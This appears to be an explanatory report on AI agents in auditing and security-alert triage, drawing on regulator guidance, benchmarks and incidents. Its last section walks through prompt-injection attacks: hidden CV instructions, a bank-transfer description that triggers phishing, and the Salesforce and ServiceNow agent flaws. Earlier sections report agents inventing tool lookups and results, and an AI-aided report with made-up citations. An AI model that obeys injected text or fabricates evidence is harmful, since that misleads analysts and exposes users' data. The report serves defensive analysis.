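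The first agents seem to have done modest tasks. According to Claw Times, a small news site, EY started with a general assistant and three specialised tools, which search and summarise documents and automate administrative tasks. Two more were due soon after, one to review auditors' workpapers and suggest improvements, and one to help document reconciliations. When PCAOB staff asked audit firms about generative AI in 2024, the firms also described mainly administrative and research uses.

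EY's announcement is good evidence that a very large firm has put agents into its auditors' daily software. It refers to "extensive and successful testing and piloting" but gives no error rates, so it provides no evidence of how accurate the agents are.

### The British regulator's guidance

The FRC wrote its March 2026 guidance for the teams in audit firms that develop such tools. It distinguishes three ways in which a tool can harm an audit:

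- **Deficient output.** The model may invent a fact, omit one or rely on an outdated memo. Errors that arise between components also belong here.
- **Misused output.** An auditor may draw the wrong conclusion from a correct result. For example, a tool may summarise the leases it finds in a set of contracts, and the auditor may take this for a summary of everything in them and overlook other obligations.
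- **Non-compliant method.** The firm's procedures may fall short of auditing standards even if the tool works and staff use it as instructed. This could happen if a firm treated a model's quick look at every contract as equal to an auditor's detailed test of each one.

The FRC describes four groups of measures to reduce the risk of deficient output: system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. One of its hypothetical examples applies all four to a tool that summarises board minutes, which auditors read to find where a company's accounts might be wrong.

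In this design, code first divides the minutes into passages and gives each a fixed reference. A model then summarises each meeting separately. With a second prompt, it looks for themes across all the meetings, such as a customer's late payments mentioned briefly in four of them. With a third, it combines the results. The model must cite a passage for every statement and include any matter that it is unsure is relevant.

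To certify the tool, the firm tests it on minutes from organisations of different sizes and sectors and improves the prompts. The FRC treats each certificate as covering one tool for one use, and a firm may have to repeat the process if an update changes the tool's performance. Auditors then learn in training that the tool sounds confident even when it is wrong. They must use the firm's tested prompts rather than write their own.

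The auditor must still read the minutes, so the tool saves little reading. It can show where to read closely, though, and may reveal something the auditor would have missed. The hypothetical firm considered whether a more complex system could make a full reading unnecessary, but decided current models were too uncertain for that.

Firms can rely more on one group of measures when they rely less on another. In the FRC's other example, a tool scores contracts to select the risky ones. Nobody has to review each score, so the firm depends much more on testing the tool before release.

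Neither example uses one model to review another's work, although the FRC recommends this as an option elsewhere in the guidance. In the tool for board minutes, a second model could compare the summary with the minutes and list what is missing. This check would add little if the auditor reads everything carefully.

A second model would be more useful for the contracts. It could score a random sample of the contracts the tool did not select, and an auditor could read those it rated risky. The two models may still miss the same clause, so the auditor should also read a few contracts that neither flagged.

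### What happens when an agent checks a million entries

Auditors usually test a sample of entries, whereas an agent can look at every one. Suppose a company has a million journal entries, of which 100 are wrong, and an agent flags 90% of the wrong entries and 0.5% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct entries | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
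| All entries | about 5,090 | about 994,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,090 flags are correct, or about one in 57. If an auditor needs ten minutes for each flag, reviewing them all takes about 850 hours. At the same false-positive rate, an agent that checked all 1.4 trillion lines in EY's platform would raise 7 billion false flags a year, or about 54,000 for each member of staff.

Checking the entries the agent flags still finds far more errors than checking the same number at random. A random sample of 5,090 entries would contain half a wrong entry on average, while the 5,090 flagged entries contain 90. But the agent has only screened the million entries, and the auditor still has to check the ones it flagged.

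Detecting more errors would barely improve the list, because an agent that found all 100 wrong entries would still raise 5,000 false flags. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would leave about 590 flags, of which 15% would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the rate would have to be about 0.009%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's rate is that low, a company would have to test it on about 33,000 correct entries and get no false flags.

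A second check can also shorten the list. Suppose another model reviews the 5,090 flags, keeps 90% of the right ones and removes 90% of the false ones. That leaves 581 flags, of which 81, or about one in seven, are right, but the audit misses nine more errors. Because models share mistakes, the second model would probably remove fewer false flags in practice.

In a soft audit, the company can check flagged amounts from largest to smallest until the recovered money no longer covers the cost of checking. It can also group flags with the same cause. If the agent has flagged 900 entries for their Sunday posting date, and the payroll system always posts on Sundays, the company can clear them all with that one explanation.

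A statutory auditor has less freedom to ignore flags. Under rules the PCAOB adopted in 2024, auditors who use criteria to select items for investigation must consider whether those items indicate a misstatement, a weak control or a risk they had missed. Sorting by size also has limits, because a small entry may matter a great deal if it hides a payment to a director. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) notes that the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission cautioned in 1999 that a numerical threshold alone can't determine whether a misstatement matters.

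The auditor also needs to know about the entries that the agent did not flag. If a random sample of 300 of them contains no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, as with 300 flawless tests of an agent. That could mean almost 10,000 wrong entries instead of ten.

The FRC recognises this trade-off. It warns that testing a whole population may be less conclusive about each item than traditional testing. But it accepts that a firm may tolerate more deficient outputs from a tool if the procedure as a whole reduces the risk of a wrong audit opinion more than the alternatives would.

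### False alarms in experiments

The 0.5% in the example is too low for some models. Panda took the financial statements of 43 large US companies and changed one number in some copies. Fourteen models then judged whether each of 105 statements was consistent, including 62 with a planted error. Nine of the models wrongly flagged 95% to 100% of the correct statements.

The arithmetic behind these false alarms was usually right. GPT-4.1, for example, added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer invoices and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged the stated total for current assets, $35.0 billion, as an error. The difference was other assets that the simplified statement did not list.

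The prompt may have encouraged this mistake, because it told the models to check a list of simplified relationships. Panda therefore warns against using the results to rank models. The results are still a good reason to include correct records in any test of an audit agent, because seven of the models caught every planted error by flagging every statement.

Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors and raised no false alarms, but some of the planted errors were recognizable by their unusual decimals. After Panda rounded the numbers, the model caught 79% of the errors, again with no false alarms. The test included only 43 correct statements, so the model's actual false-positive rate could be as high as 8%.

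Ordinary code had the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. A program that checked 15 accounting relationships raised no false alarms but missed 47% of the errors in the full collection. When Panda extended it to 30 relationships, the program caught every error but also wrongly flagged every correct statement.

Whether extra flags are worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) calculated this for simulated Brazilian companies with errors in their tax records. A missed error cost the expected fine or tax bill, and a false finding cost R$250 of professional time.

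In 60 simulated company years, adding an agent to a strong set of coded rules produced 9 more correct findings and 123 more false ones. The average cost fell by R$679 per company year, but this could be due to chance, and the agent raised the cost in 45 of the 54 cases where it made a difference. If a false finding cost more than about R$581, the agent would raise the average cost.

Another design used the same model only to transcribe scanned pages, then applied the coded rules to the text. It cost less than the combination of rules and agent in 54 of the 60 company-years and never cost more. Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory because one of the study's validity checks failed.

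They also found a case where the agent looked better than it was. On records with new wording, the agent beat the rules by a wide margin, but most of the advantage came from a date format the rules could not read. The agent found all 15 errors of this type and the rules found none. On three other types of error, where the wording itself had changed, the agent found only 20 of 45 errors. Adding the date format to the rules would have been much cheaper than running the agent.

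### How well agents complete audit work

The experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closest to the work of a junior auditor. An agent received the files for an audit, 179 on average, and had to complete a workpaper, a spreadsheet where auditors record procedures, evidence and conclusions. The 45 workpapers came from six invented companies, and 11 models attempted each one eight times. A workpaper passed only if it met every criterion that applied, about ten on average.

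| Workpaper | Estimated time for an auditor | Average pass rate of the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of journal entries | 2–4 hours | 95% |
| Money owed to suppliers | 4–6 hours | 68% |
| Cash | 3–5 hours | 56% |
| Fixed assets | 2–4 hours | 54% |
| Debt | 3–5 hours | 52% |
| Risky journal entries | 6–10 hours | 17% |
| Revenue | 8–12 hours | 8% |
| Money owed by customers | 6–10 hours | 4% |

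The agents typically took 7 to 12 minutes, but they did worst on the workpapers that take auditors longest, where they could save the most time. The auditors' times exclude senior review and corrections, so the real time saving would be smaller.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate in the main comparison, passing 69% of single attempts. It passed all eight attempts on 44% of the workpapers, compared with the 5% expected if its failures had been spread evenly across them. Its failures were concentrated in certain workpapers, so a firm could assign those to staff.

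The model's settings mattered as much as the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra passed 24% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 71% at its highest. The cost per workpaper rose from $1.32 to $8.27, still far less than the cost of several hours of an auditor's time.

Huang and colleagues also tested models on reviewing workpapers, the job EY planned for one of its next agents. Ten models received the same 45 completed workpapers, 13 of which already met all the criteria, and had to correct any errors. After Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed them, 28 met all the criteria. After review by each of the other models, between 15 and 21 did, and some individual workpapers got worse.

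A review by a strong model is clearly useful, but it may be no better than having that model do the work itself. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 62% of the workpapers when it corrected another model's work, compared with 69% when it started from a blank template. Each model reviewed each workpaper only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

These pass rates may overstate how well agents would do in a real audit. A workpaper could pass despite errors that the criteria didn't cover, the files were more orderly than many clients' records, and the agents never had to ask a client for a missing document. The company Modus Audit supported the research, and several of the researchers worked there.

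Agents did much worse on bookkeeping tasks that left more of the method to them. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks such as reconciling accounts and calculating accruals, which are costs a company has incurred but not yet recorded. The instructions did not explain methods that a competent accountant would know, and the files contained deliberate contradictions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56% of the grading criteria on average. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts.

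The workpapers in the audit experiment, by contrast, came with written procedures. This may explain part of the gap, although most of the models in the bookkeeping test were also older. Benchek and colleagues examined failed attempts by the three best models and attributed 59% to 79% of them to faulty reasoning. Failures to find information or follow instructions were much less common.

Tests of single tasks also miss errors that build up over time. AccountingBench, a 2025 test from Penrose Labs, therefore had agents close the books of a real software company and compared the results with a human accountant's. The test used a year of the company's finances, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*.

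The length matters because each month starts from the balances of the one before. If an agent records a £500 subscription twice every month, the accounts are off by £500 at the end of January and by £6,000 at the end of December. An auditor who tested only January might consider the error too small to pursue. A company that uses an agent for bookkeeping should compare its balances with bank statements every month, and correct the cause of any difference before the agent starts the next month.

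Agents can save accountants time. Stanford GSB describes a study in which accountants who used AI finalised monthly statements 7.5 days faster than those using traditional methods. The study combined a survey of 277 accountants with data from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Firms that adopt AI may already have been better organised, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

### Deloitte Australia's invented references

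In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. This was an assurance review rather than an audit of accounts. In an assurance review, an independent firm examines whether a system works as intended.

Deloitte's report of 4 July 2025 cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. According to Newsday (2025), Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, said he had raised the alarm. DEWR (2025) told Deloitte that the errors risked undermining the "substance and credibility" of the work.

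A corrected version, published on 3 October, disclosed that Deloitte had used a set of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to deal with "traceability and documentation gaps" (*Deloitte AI report*, 2025). The tools ran on the department's cloud system and under its licence. The disclosure does not establish that GPT-4o invented the references, though Rudge called them hallucinations and language models are known to invent plausible sources.

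Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The first correction missed some errors, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records that a further corrected version replaced the report in February 2026.

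DEWR (2025) described the first revision as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. But readers of an assurance report need the references to judge whether its conclusions are sound, and one invented source gives them reason to doubt the others.

Deloitte could have caught these errors with little effort. Code can look up each cited paper in a library catalogue and search for each quotation in the published judgment. A person then only has to examine the references the code can't find and check that the others support the report's claims.

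## Using agents to triage security alerts

Deloitte corrected its references three months after publishing them. A security team has less time, because an intruder may be copying files while an analyst is still reading the alert.

Most alerts in a security operations centre (SOC) come from a database that collects the company's logs and checks them against rules. In many alerts, the activity did match a rule but was harmless, and an analyst has to know the company to recognise this.

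### One suspicious login from start to finish

Suppose someone logs in to a payroll clerk's account at 2:14 a.m. from a country where the account has never been used. The agent first gathers the account's recent login records, which show six failed attempts just before the successful one. It then queries other systems to find out who owns the internet address, whether the company recognizes the device and whether the clerk is travelling, before comparing possible explanations for the login.

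| Explanation | What the agent should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| The clerk is travelling | Her usual laptop and a trip in her calendar |
| She is using a service that routes her traffic through another country | Her usual laptop and an address that belongs to such a service |
| Someone has stolen her password | An unknown device and unusual activity after the login |

The device is unknown, the calendar shows no trip, and three minutes after the login someone set the account to forward all email to an outside address. The agent concludes that this is an attack, so it escalates the case to an analyst or contains the attack itself, for example by disabling the account. If the evidence had pointed to a trip, the agent could have closed the alert.

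Agents can go wrong when they consider only one explanation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that found seven successful logins to one email account within three minutes and called them an attack, with a stated confidence of 95%. A second agent, which saw the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, objected that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same records. A third agent agreed with the second, and the alert was harmless.

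### Recommending, closing and acting

The same verdict can do very different amounts of damage, depending on what the agent may do with it.

| What the agent may do | If it mistakes an attack for harmless activity | If it mistakes harmless activity for an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a verdict | The analyst may agree and miss the attack | The analyst wastes some time |
| Close alerts | Nobody looks, and the intruder carries on | The alert stays in the analysts' queue |
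| Act on an account or machine | The intruder carries on | A legitimate user loses access, or a service stops |

An agent can cause harm even if it only makes recommendations. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports an experiment by Microsoft, which sells the agent. In the experiment, 167 security analysts each sorted 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Bono changed the agent's verdict on one malicious email per analyst to "not malicious". Of the analysts who saw the wrong verdict, 46% missed the malicious email, compared with 17% of those who worked without the agent.

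Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reading emails the agent labels harmless, since they tend to agree with it anyway. Microsoft's product closes those reports automatically. But when the agent wrongly labelled malicious emails harmless, analysts who saw that verdict still caught 54% of them, and with automatic closing they would have caught none. The main argument for automatic closing is therefore that it saves time. In the experiment, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly because they could skip the emails it had labelled harmless. That figure assumes an agent that makes no mistakes, and it fell to 3.1 with a less accurate agent and more malicious emails.

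*REFINE* (2026) tested automatic alert closing in an industrial company's SOC. It treats closing a real attack as a worse error than leaving a false alarm open, since the false alarm only stays in the queue. The system is therefore designed to close as many false alarms as it can without closing any attacks.

For actions such as disabling an account, the cost of a false alarm matters much more. Acting immediately is worthwhile when

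**probability of an attack × harm avoided by acting now > probability of a false alarm × cost of acting wrongly**

Suppose that waiting for an analyst would let a real intruder do $50,000 more damage, and that locking out a payroll clerk by mistake costs $200 in lost work. The agent should lock the account if the probability of an attack is above 0.4%. If the action were shutting down the company's online shop server, and doing so by mistake cost $100,000, the probability would have to be above 67%. A company should therefore set permissions for each type of account and machine rather than use one confidence threshold for all of them. It can also lower the cost of mistakes by choosing milder actions, such as ending the session and asking the user to prove her identity again.

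### Timing analysts with and without an agent

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, measured how much time an agent saves on real alerts. Two of the researchers worked as first-line analysts in a university's security operations center and built an agent that searched its logs and other tools. They then handled eight real tickets both by hand and with the agent, alternating which came first.

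| Average time per ticket | By hand | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Four tickets handled by hand first | 15 min 54 s | 6 min 56 s |
| Four tickets handled with the agent first | 10 min 24 s | 9 min 59 s |
| All eight tickets | 13 min 9 s | 8 min 28 s |

The agent reduced the total time by 36%, which the paper gives as approximately 40%. Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from familiarity, because people work faster on a ticket they have already seen. A fairer comparison uses only the first attempt at each ticket. First attempts took 15 minutes 54 seconds by hand and 9 minutes 59 seconds with the agent, which is 37% less, although the tickets were different.

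Eight tickets are too few for a reliable estimate, and the people who timed the work had also built the tool. The study also did not measure how the agent affected analysts' accuracy. In one case, the agent classified a web request as an attack on a database and recommended isolating the server. An analyst told it to look at the actual traffic, which turned out to be a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. Without that analyst, an agent with permission to act could have taken a working server offline.

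*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, longer study in a university SOC, in which other analysts used the agent on live tickets for four months. They reused its output in more than 90% of their closing reports on those tickets, and the most frequent users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. That estimate relies on the analysts' own reports of how long manual work takes, and reusing the agent's output doesn't prove that it was right. The agent's tools could only read data, so a failed investigation wasted time but changed nothing in the university's systems.

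### A small toolkit compared with a summary

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) tested how much an agent gains from a few well-chosen tools. They gave four small models logs from a web server and an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". The logs included a half-hour period when an attacker was trying to guess a password and another when nothing was wrong.

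In the simple version, the model received an overview of the network logs and gave a verdict. In the other version, one model call chose up to four prepared database queries, could add one of its own, and requested keyword searches of the remaining logs. Code ran the searches and limited the number of results. A second call summarised the evidence, and a third either gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or requested one more round of searches.

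With the overview alone, the models recognised the attack in none of 400 runs, answering "uncertain" in 264 and "benign" in 136. With the toolkit, they recognised it in 93% of runs. The improvement came from better evidence as well as better structure around the model. The overview covered only network traffic, while the toolkit could also search the login records, where the agent found 286 failed logins for one user. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* mistakenly said that both versions had the same data, and attributed the improvement almost entirely to the structure.

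The toolkit did less well on harmless activity. The models gave the right verdict in 57% of those runs and were uncertain in almost all the others. GPT-5-mini, which recognised the attack every time, never called the harmless period benign, so it would have sent every false alarm to an analyst. All the runs used the same two half-hour periods, so they show that the agent gives fairly consistent answers about one attack, but not how well it would recognise others.

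### Classifying alerts without any context

In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (2026), Rieger, Shah and colleagues at the University of Gloucestershire tested models that had no tools. They staged attacks and ordinary activity in a small test network, then selected 178 alerts, of which 104 came from attacks. Eight models judged each alert separately, with only a short instruction. The table shows five of them and a linear support vector machine (SVM), a much simpler program that learns from labelled examples which words distinguish alerts caused by attacks from the rest.

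| | Attacks missed, out of 104 | Harmless alerts called attacks, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 4 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 52 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 46 | 8 |
| Linear SVM | about 11 | 10 |

The models that missed few attacks mostly did so by calling nearly everything an attack. The SVM had the best balance between missed attacks and false alarms, but it had learned from other alerts in the same test network, while the language models had received no examples. The SVM might do worse on a new kind of attack. Still, a company with a few hundred labelled alerts should try a simple classifier before it pays for a language model.

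The models were worse at assigning priorities. The researchers hid the priority level that the monitoring software assigns to each alert by default, and counted a model's answer as correct if it matched that level. The best model was correct for half of the alerts, whereas always answering "low" would have been correct for 76% of them. Some of the models' disagreements with the default may have been reasonable.

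The models in this study are now old, and more than half of the alerts came from attacks, far more than in a normal SOC. A model that wrongly flags a third of harmless alerts would be useless in a normal SOC, where almost all alerts are harmless.

### Newer tests of whole investigations

The most detailed independent test comes from Tsegai and colleagues in October 2026. Their test system replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack. For each of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack, the agent had to decide what to search for and whether to dismiss or escalate the alert.

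Five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which made a few searches and then decided, did best. Designs that reviewed their own decisions in the same conversation introduced more errors than they fixed. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132.

Agents missed many attacks after their searches found nothing. One design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but only 30% when at least one search returned some. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. Across all five designs, attacks made up 18% of the alerts that agents dismissed without finding any records, the same share as among all alerts, so these dismissals were no better than closing alerts at random.

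Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that treats an empty search as inconclusive and requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. One agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18% of all alerts to analysts. It cost about 11 cents per alert, so a security operations center with 5,000 alerts a day would pay about $545 a day.

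The reviewing agents changed 31 verdicts, all correctly, but each change dismissed a false alarm, so they did not reduce the number of missed attacks. In a smaller test, the investigating agent alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from how the investigating agent gathers and records evidence.

The test was also easier than it looks. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A single line of code that escalated every alert from those two rules would have beaten all the agents. A real company can't use that shortcut, because harmless visitors cause web errors too. The system also caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recorded attack, but both recordings came from the same collection.

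Two other tests give very different results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 100 alerts, half of them from attacks, and got 98 right. Each alert came with a selected recording of network traffic, so the model didn't have to find the evidence itself.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026) used a model to filter alerts before analysts saw them. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it an attack. For 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier software had detected, it closed every alert, so the attack never reached the analysts' queue. A company therefore has to test whether an agent can safely close alerts using its own logs and tools.

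### Lookups that never happened

An agent may also report evidence that it never collected. For example, it might write that a file is clean according to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs, without having contacted VirusTotal. An analyst reading the report can't tell that the result was invented.

The security software company Elastic built its 2026 evaluation to catch this failure. It places traces of an invented attack in a live copy of its product and gives each model the same agent, tools and 21 tasks. One task is to check a suspicious file with VirusTotal. The file's fingerprint belongs to a harmless test file that antivirus programs deliberately flag, so the correct result is always "malicious". The system records every tool call, including what the model sent and received.

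A human or a model then grades the records without knowing which model produced them. An answer that lacks the required tool calls can score at most 6 out of 10, even if it is correct. Elastic counts crashes and timeouts separately, so they don't affect the quality score.

In Elastic's published results, scores for analysing alerts ranged from 0 for Kimi K2.6 to 9 for several Claude models. Elastic advises against using a model for a task on which it scores 5 or less. But an answer without the required lookups can score 6, so a model could skip them every time and still avoid that warning. The main scenario is always a real attack, which makes it a poor test of whether a model can recognise a false alarm. Elastic has an interest in showing that its product works well with many models, and it does not publish how often each one invented a lookup.

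Independent research suggests that the program running the model often contributes to an agent's errors. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined faulty runs by 13 models and found invented tool results in 0% to 42.5% of them, depending on the model. In 462 of 469 runs in which a commercial model made no tool call, the model had written its tool request and its final answer together. The program read the final answer first and ended the run before carrying out the request. Making the model stop after each request would prevent this error.

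Agents can also invent results after a real lookup fails. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made tools fail in 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. A monitor that compared the agent's work with the tools' actual output reduced the average rate of these answers from 17.3% to 10.8%.

The list of lookups in each report should therefore come from the tools' own records, like the list of actions in a handover to staff. It should show whether each lookup found something, found nothing or failed. If a required lookup is missing or failed, the code should prevent the agent from closing the alert. This proves that the lookup took place, but an intruder may have altered the records it searched.

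### One missed intrusion every five days

Suppose a security operations center receives 5,000 alerts a day, 10 of which come from real intrusions, and each intrusion causes only one alert. If the center's agent wrongly closes 2% of the real alerts, it misses an average of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 intrusions a day, or 73 a year.

The SOC would probably not notice the missed intrusions. If the agent closes 4,500 alerts a day and misses one intrusion every five days, 99.996% of its closures are correct. Nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, as a customer would about a wrongly refused refund, so unless someone rechecks closed alerts, the SOC learns of a miss only when the damage appears.

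The alerts for this second look should include a random sample, because analysts left to choose tend to pick alerts that look suspicious, and the agent's worst mistakes may be among those that look routine. But random checks can't find most missed intrusions. If analysts re-examine 50 closed alerts a day, at 13 minutes each, they spend about 11 hours a day and find a missed intrusion about once every 450 days.

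The same sample is much more likely to reveal an agent that is failing badly. If the agent closes half of the real alerts, as the model in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* sometimes did, it misses five intrusions a day, and one would appear in the sample about every 18 days. Analysts may also notice when the agent was right to close an alert but reasoned badly, for example by relying on a failed search.

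A SOC can get more from the same hours by adding checks where mistakes are likely or would do serious harm, such as on alerts that the agent closed after empty searches and alerts about administrators' accounts. To measure the miss rate, the SOC can stage harmless attacks, as Rieger and colleagues did with a public library of test attacks. If the agent escalates all of 150 varied attacks, its miss rate on attacks like these is probably below 2%, though real intruders may be harder to recognise than attacks from a well-known library.

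Whoever rechecks an alert should not see the agent's verdict first. In Bono's study, analysts missed far more malicious emails when they had seen a wrong verdict. Reviewers influenced in the same way would miss some of the agent's errors, making it seem more accurate than it is.

### Coverage, speed and practice

An agent can find attacks in alerts that nobody would otherwise read. Suppose there are the same 10 intrusions a day, but analysts have time for only 45% of alerts. If they miss 17% of the attacks in those alerts, they catch about 3.7 a day. An agent that investigates the other 55% and misses 40% of the attacks there would find another 3.3. If it also escalated 1% of the harmless alerts, analysts would have about 27 more false alarms to check each day, which would take roughly six hours.

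If the same agent replaced the analysts, it would catch 6 intrusions a day instead of the 7 that they catch together. The case for closing alerts automatically is therefore strongest for the backlog and for types of alert where tests show that the agent misses no more attacks than people do.

Speed matters most for containment. An intruder who logs in at 2:14 a.m. may have finished before the morning shift arrives, so a SOC without night staff has good reason to let an agent end sessions or lock ordinary accounts. It has less reason to let the agent close alerts at night, since closing them can wait for an analyst.

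None of these studies tracked the effect on analysts' skills, which is harder to measure. Many analysts learn what normal activity looks like in their company by doing first-line work. In the university SOC, students stay for one or two years, and the job is also part of their training. The analyst who doubted the supposed database attack needed that kind of experience. On another ticket, the agent's tools could not decode a piece of network traffic, so the analyst had to decode it by hand.

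If an agent takes over the routine alerts, new analysts will see mostly difficult cases and may not learn to recognise ordinary ones. To give them practice, a SOC can have them investigate part of the random sample from the raw logs, without the agent's report.

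## Protecting agents from manipulated inputs

Some text in a company's logs comes from outsiders. When someone tries to log in, for example, the log may record whatever name they typed, and an agent that triages alerts will read it. An intruder can therefore try to influence the agent through the log. One way to do this is prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

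Ordinary error rates are a poor measure of an agent's vulnerability to manipulated inputs, because attackers deliberately look for inputs that make it fail. If an agent resists 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

A shop's instructions, the customer's message and the documents the agent has looked up all reach the model as one stretch of text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a model only predicts what comes next and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. If a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, a candidate with no access to the recruiter's system may still get a better score by hiding a sentence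 in the CV that tells the model to approve it.

Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no such separation, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. David C compares a model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using its permissions for them.

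Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by marking outside text as data or by training the model to prioritize the company's instructions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contrasts marking, which it treats as a heuristic, with designs that keep outside text away from the component that plans tool calls.

### How manipulated text reaches agents

Customers write directly to customer-service agents, suppliers write the invoices that audit agents check, and intruders can influence the logs that security agents read. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are already developing tools to attack agents through such material.

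Manipulated inputs can harm the person using the agent. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) reports that the description of a €0.02 bank transfer could make the online bank's assistant show the recipient a personalised phishing message when the recipient merely asked about recent transactions. A filter on customers' messages would not have caught this, because the harmful text came from the bank's records.

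Agents can also pass manipulated text to one another. Suppose an agent reads an invoice that falsely says the finance director has approved it, and writes "approved by the finance director" in its summary. The payment agent then receives the supplier's claim as another agent's finding. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose output other agents trust. In this example, an attacker who gains control of a minor tool in the agent's workflow can change contracts and approve payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. Hand-off notes should therefore give the source of each claim, and code should look up approvals in the company's own system.

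A second-opinion model that reads the same invoice may be misled by the same false claim. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* adds that a small checking model may fail to detect a disguised instruction that the main model can decode and follow. A checker as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive.

One remedy is to show the checker only the proposed action and the company's own records. But then it can't judge whether a customer's excuse is reasonable or whether the customer agreed to a change. For those questions, a shop could use a checker that reads the conversation, and let code enforce the payment limit whatever the checker concludes.

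### Two flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's product for running agents on a company's customer and sales records. In 2025, researchers showed that a flaw called ForcedLeak could expose information about potential customers. According to Willison (2025), a domain on Agentforce's trusted list had expired, so the researchers could register it and receive the data there. Salesforce corrected the list and then stopped its agents from creating links to any domain that the company using them had not approved. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators must therefore list every outside domain their agents need or risk disruption.

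A year later, researchers at the security company Zenity disclosed a way around that protection and named the attack SalesBleed. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that text from a public enquiry form could make an agent reveal company names, deal sizes and other sales data. The attacker needed no account, and no employee had to click on anything.

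The leak was possible because the agent had a tool for querying records, which in a typical installation could reach customer accounts and contacts. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and on 18 August Salesforce fixed the gap in its link control that had let the data out. A company should also restrict what the agent can read, since an agent that sorts enquiries from strangers doesn't need access to the size of other customers' deals.

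### An identity failure at ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run IT help desks and other internal services. A flaw in its AI platform let someone who had not logged in impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public catalogue, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

The flaw began with weak authentication rather than prompt injection. AppOmni, the security company that found it, explains that ServiceNow's platform accepted an email address as proof of identity. AppOmni considered the impersonation relatively harmless by itself, but it became critical because ServiceNow also supplied an agent that could create records in any table, including the one that assigns administrator rights. The catalogue entry classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges".

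On 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni's report, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts. It also gave the fix to customers who run their own copies, according to The Hacker News (2026). ServiceNow removed the agent as well. The entry recorded no known exploitation as of January 2026. An input filter would have helped little, because an impersonator's request can look exactly like a real administrator's.

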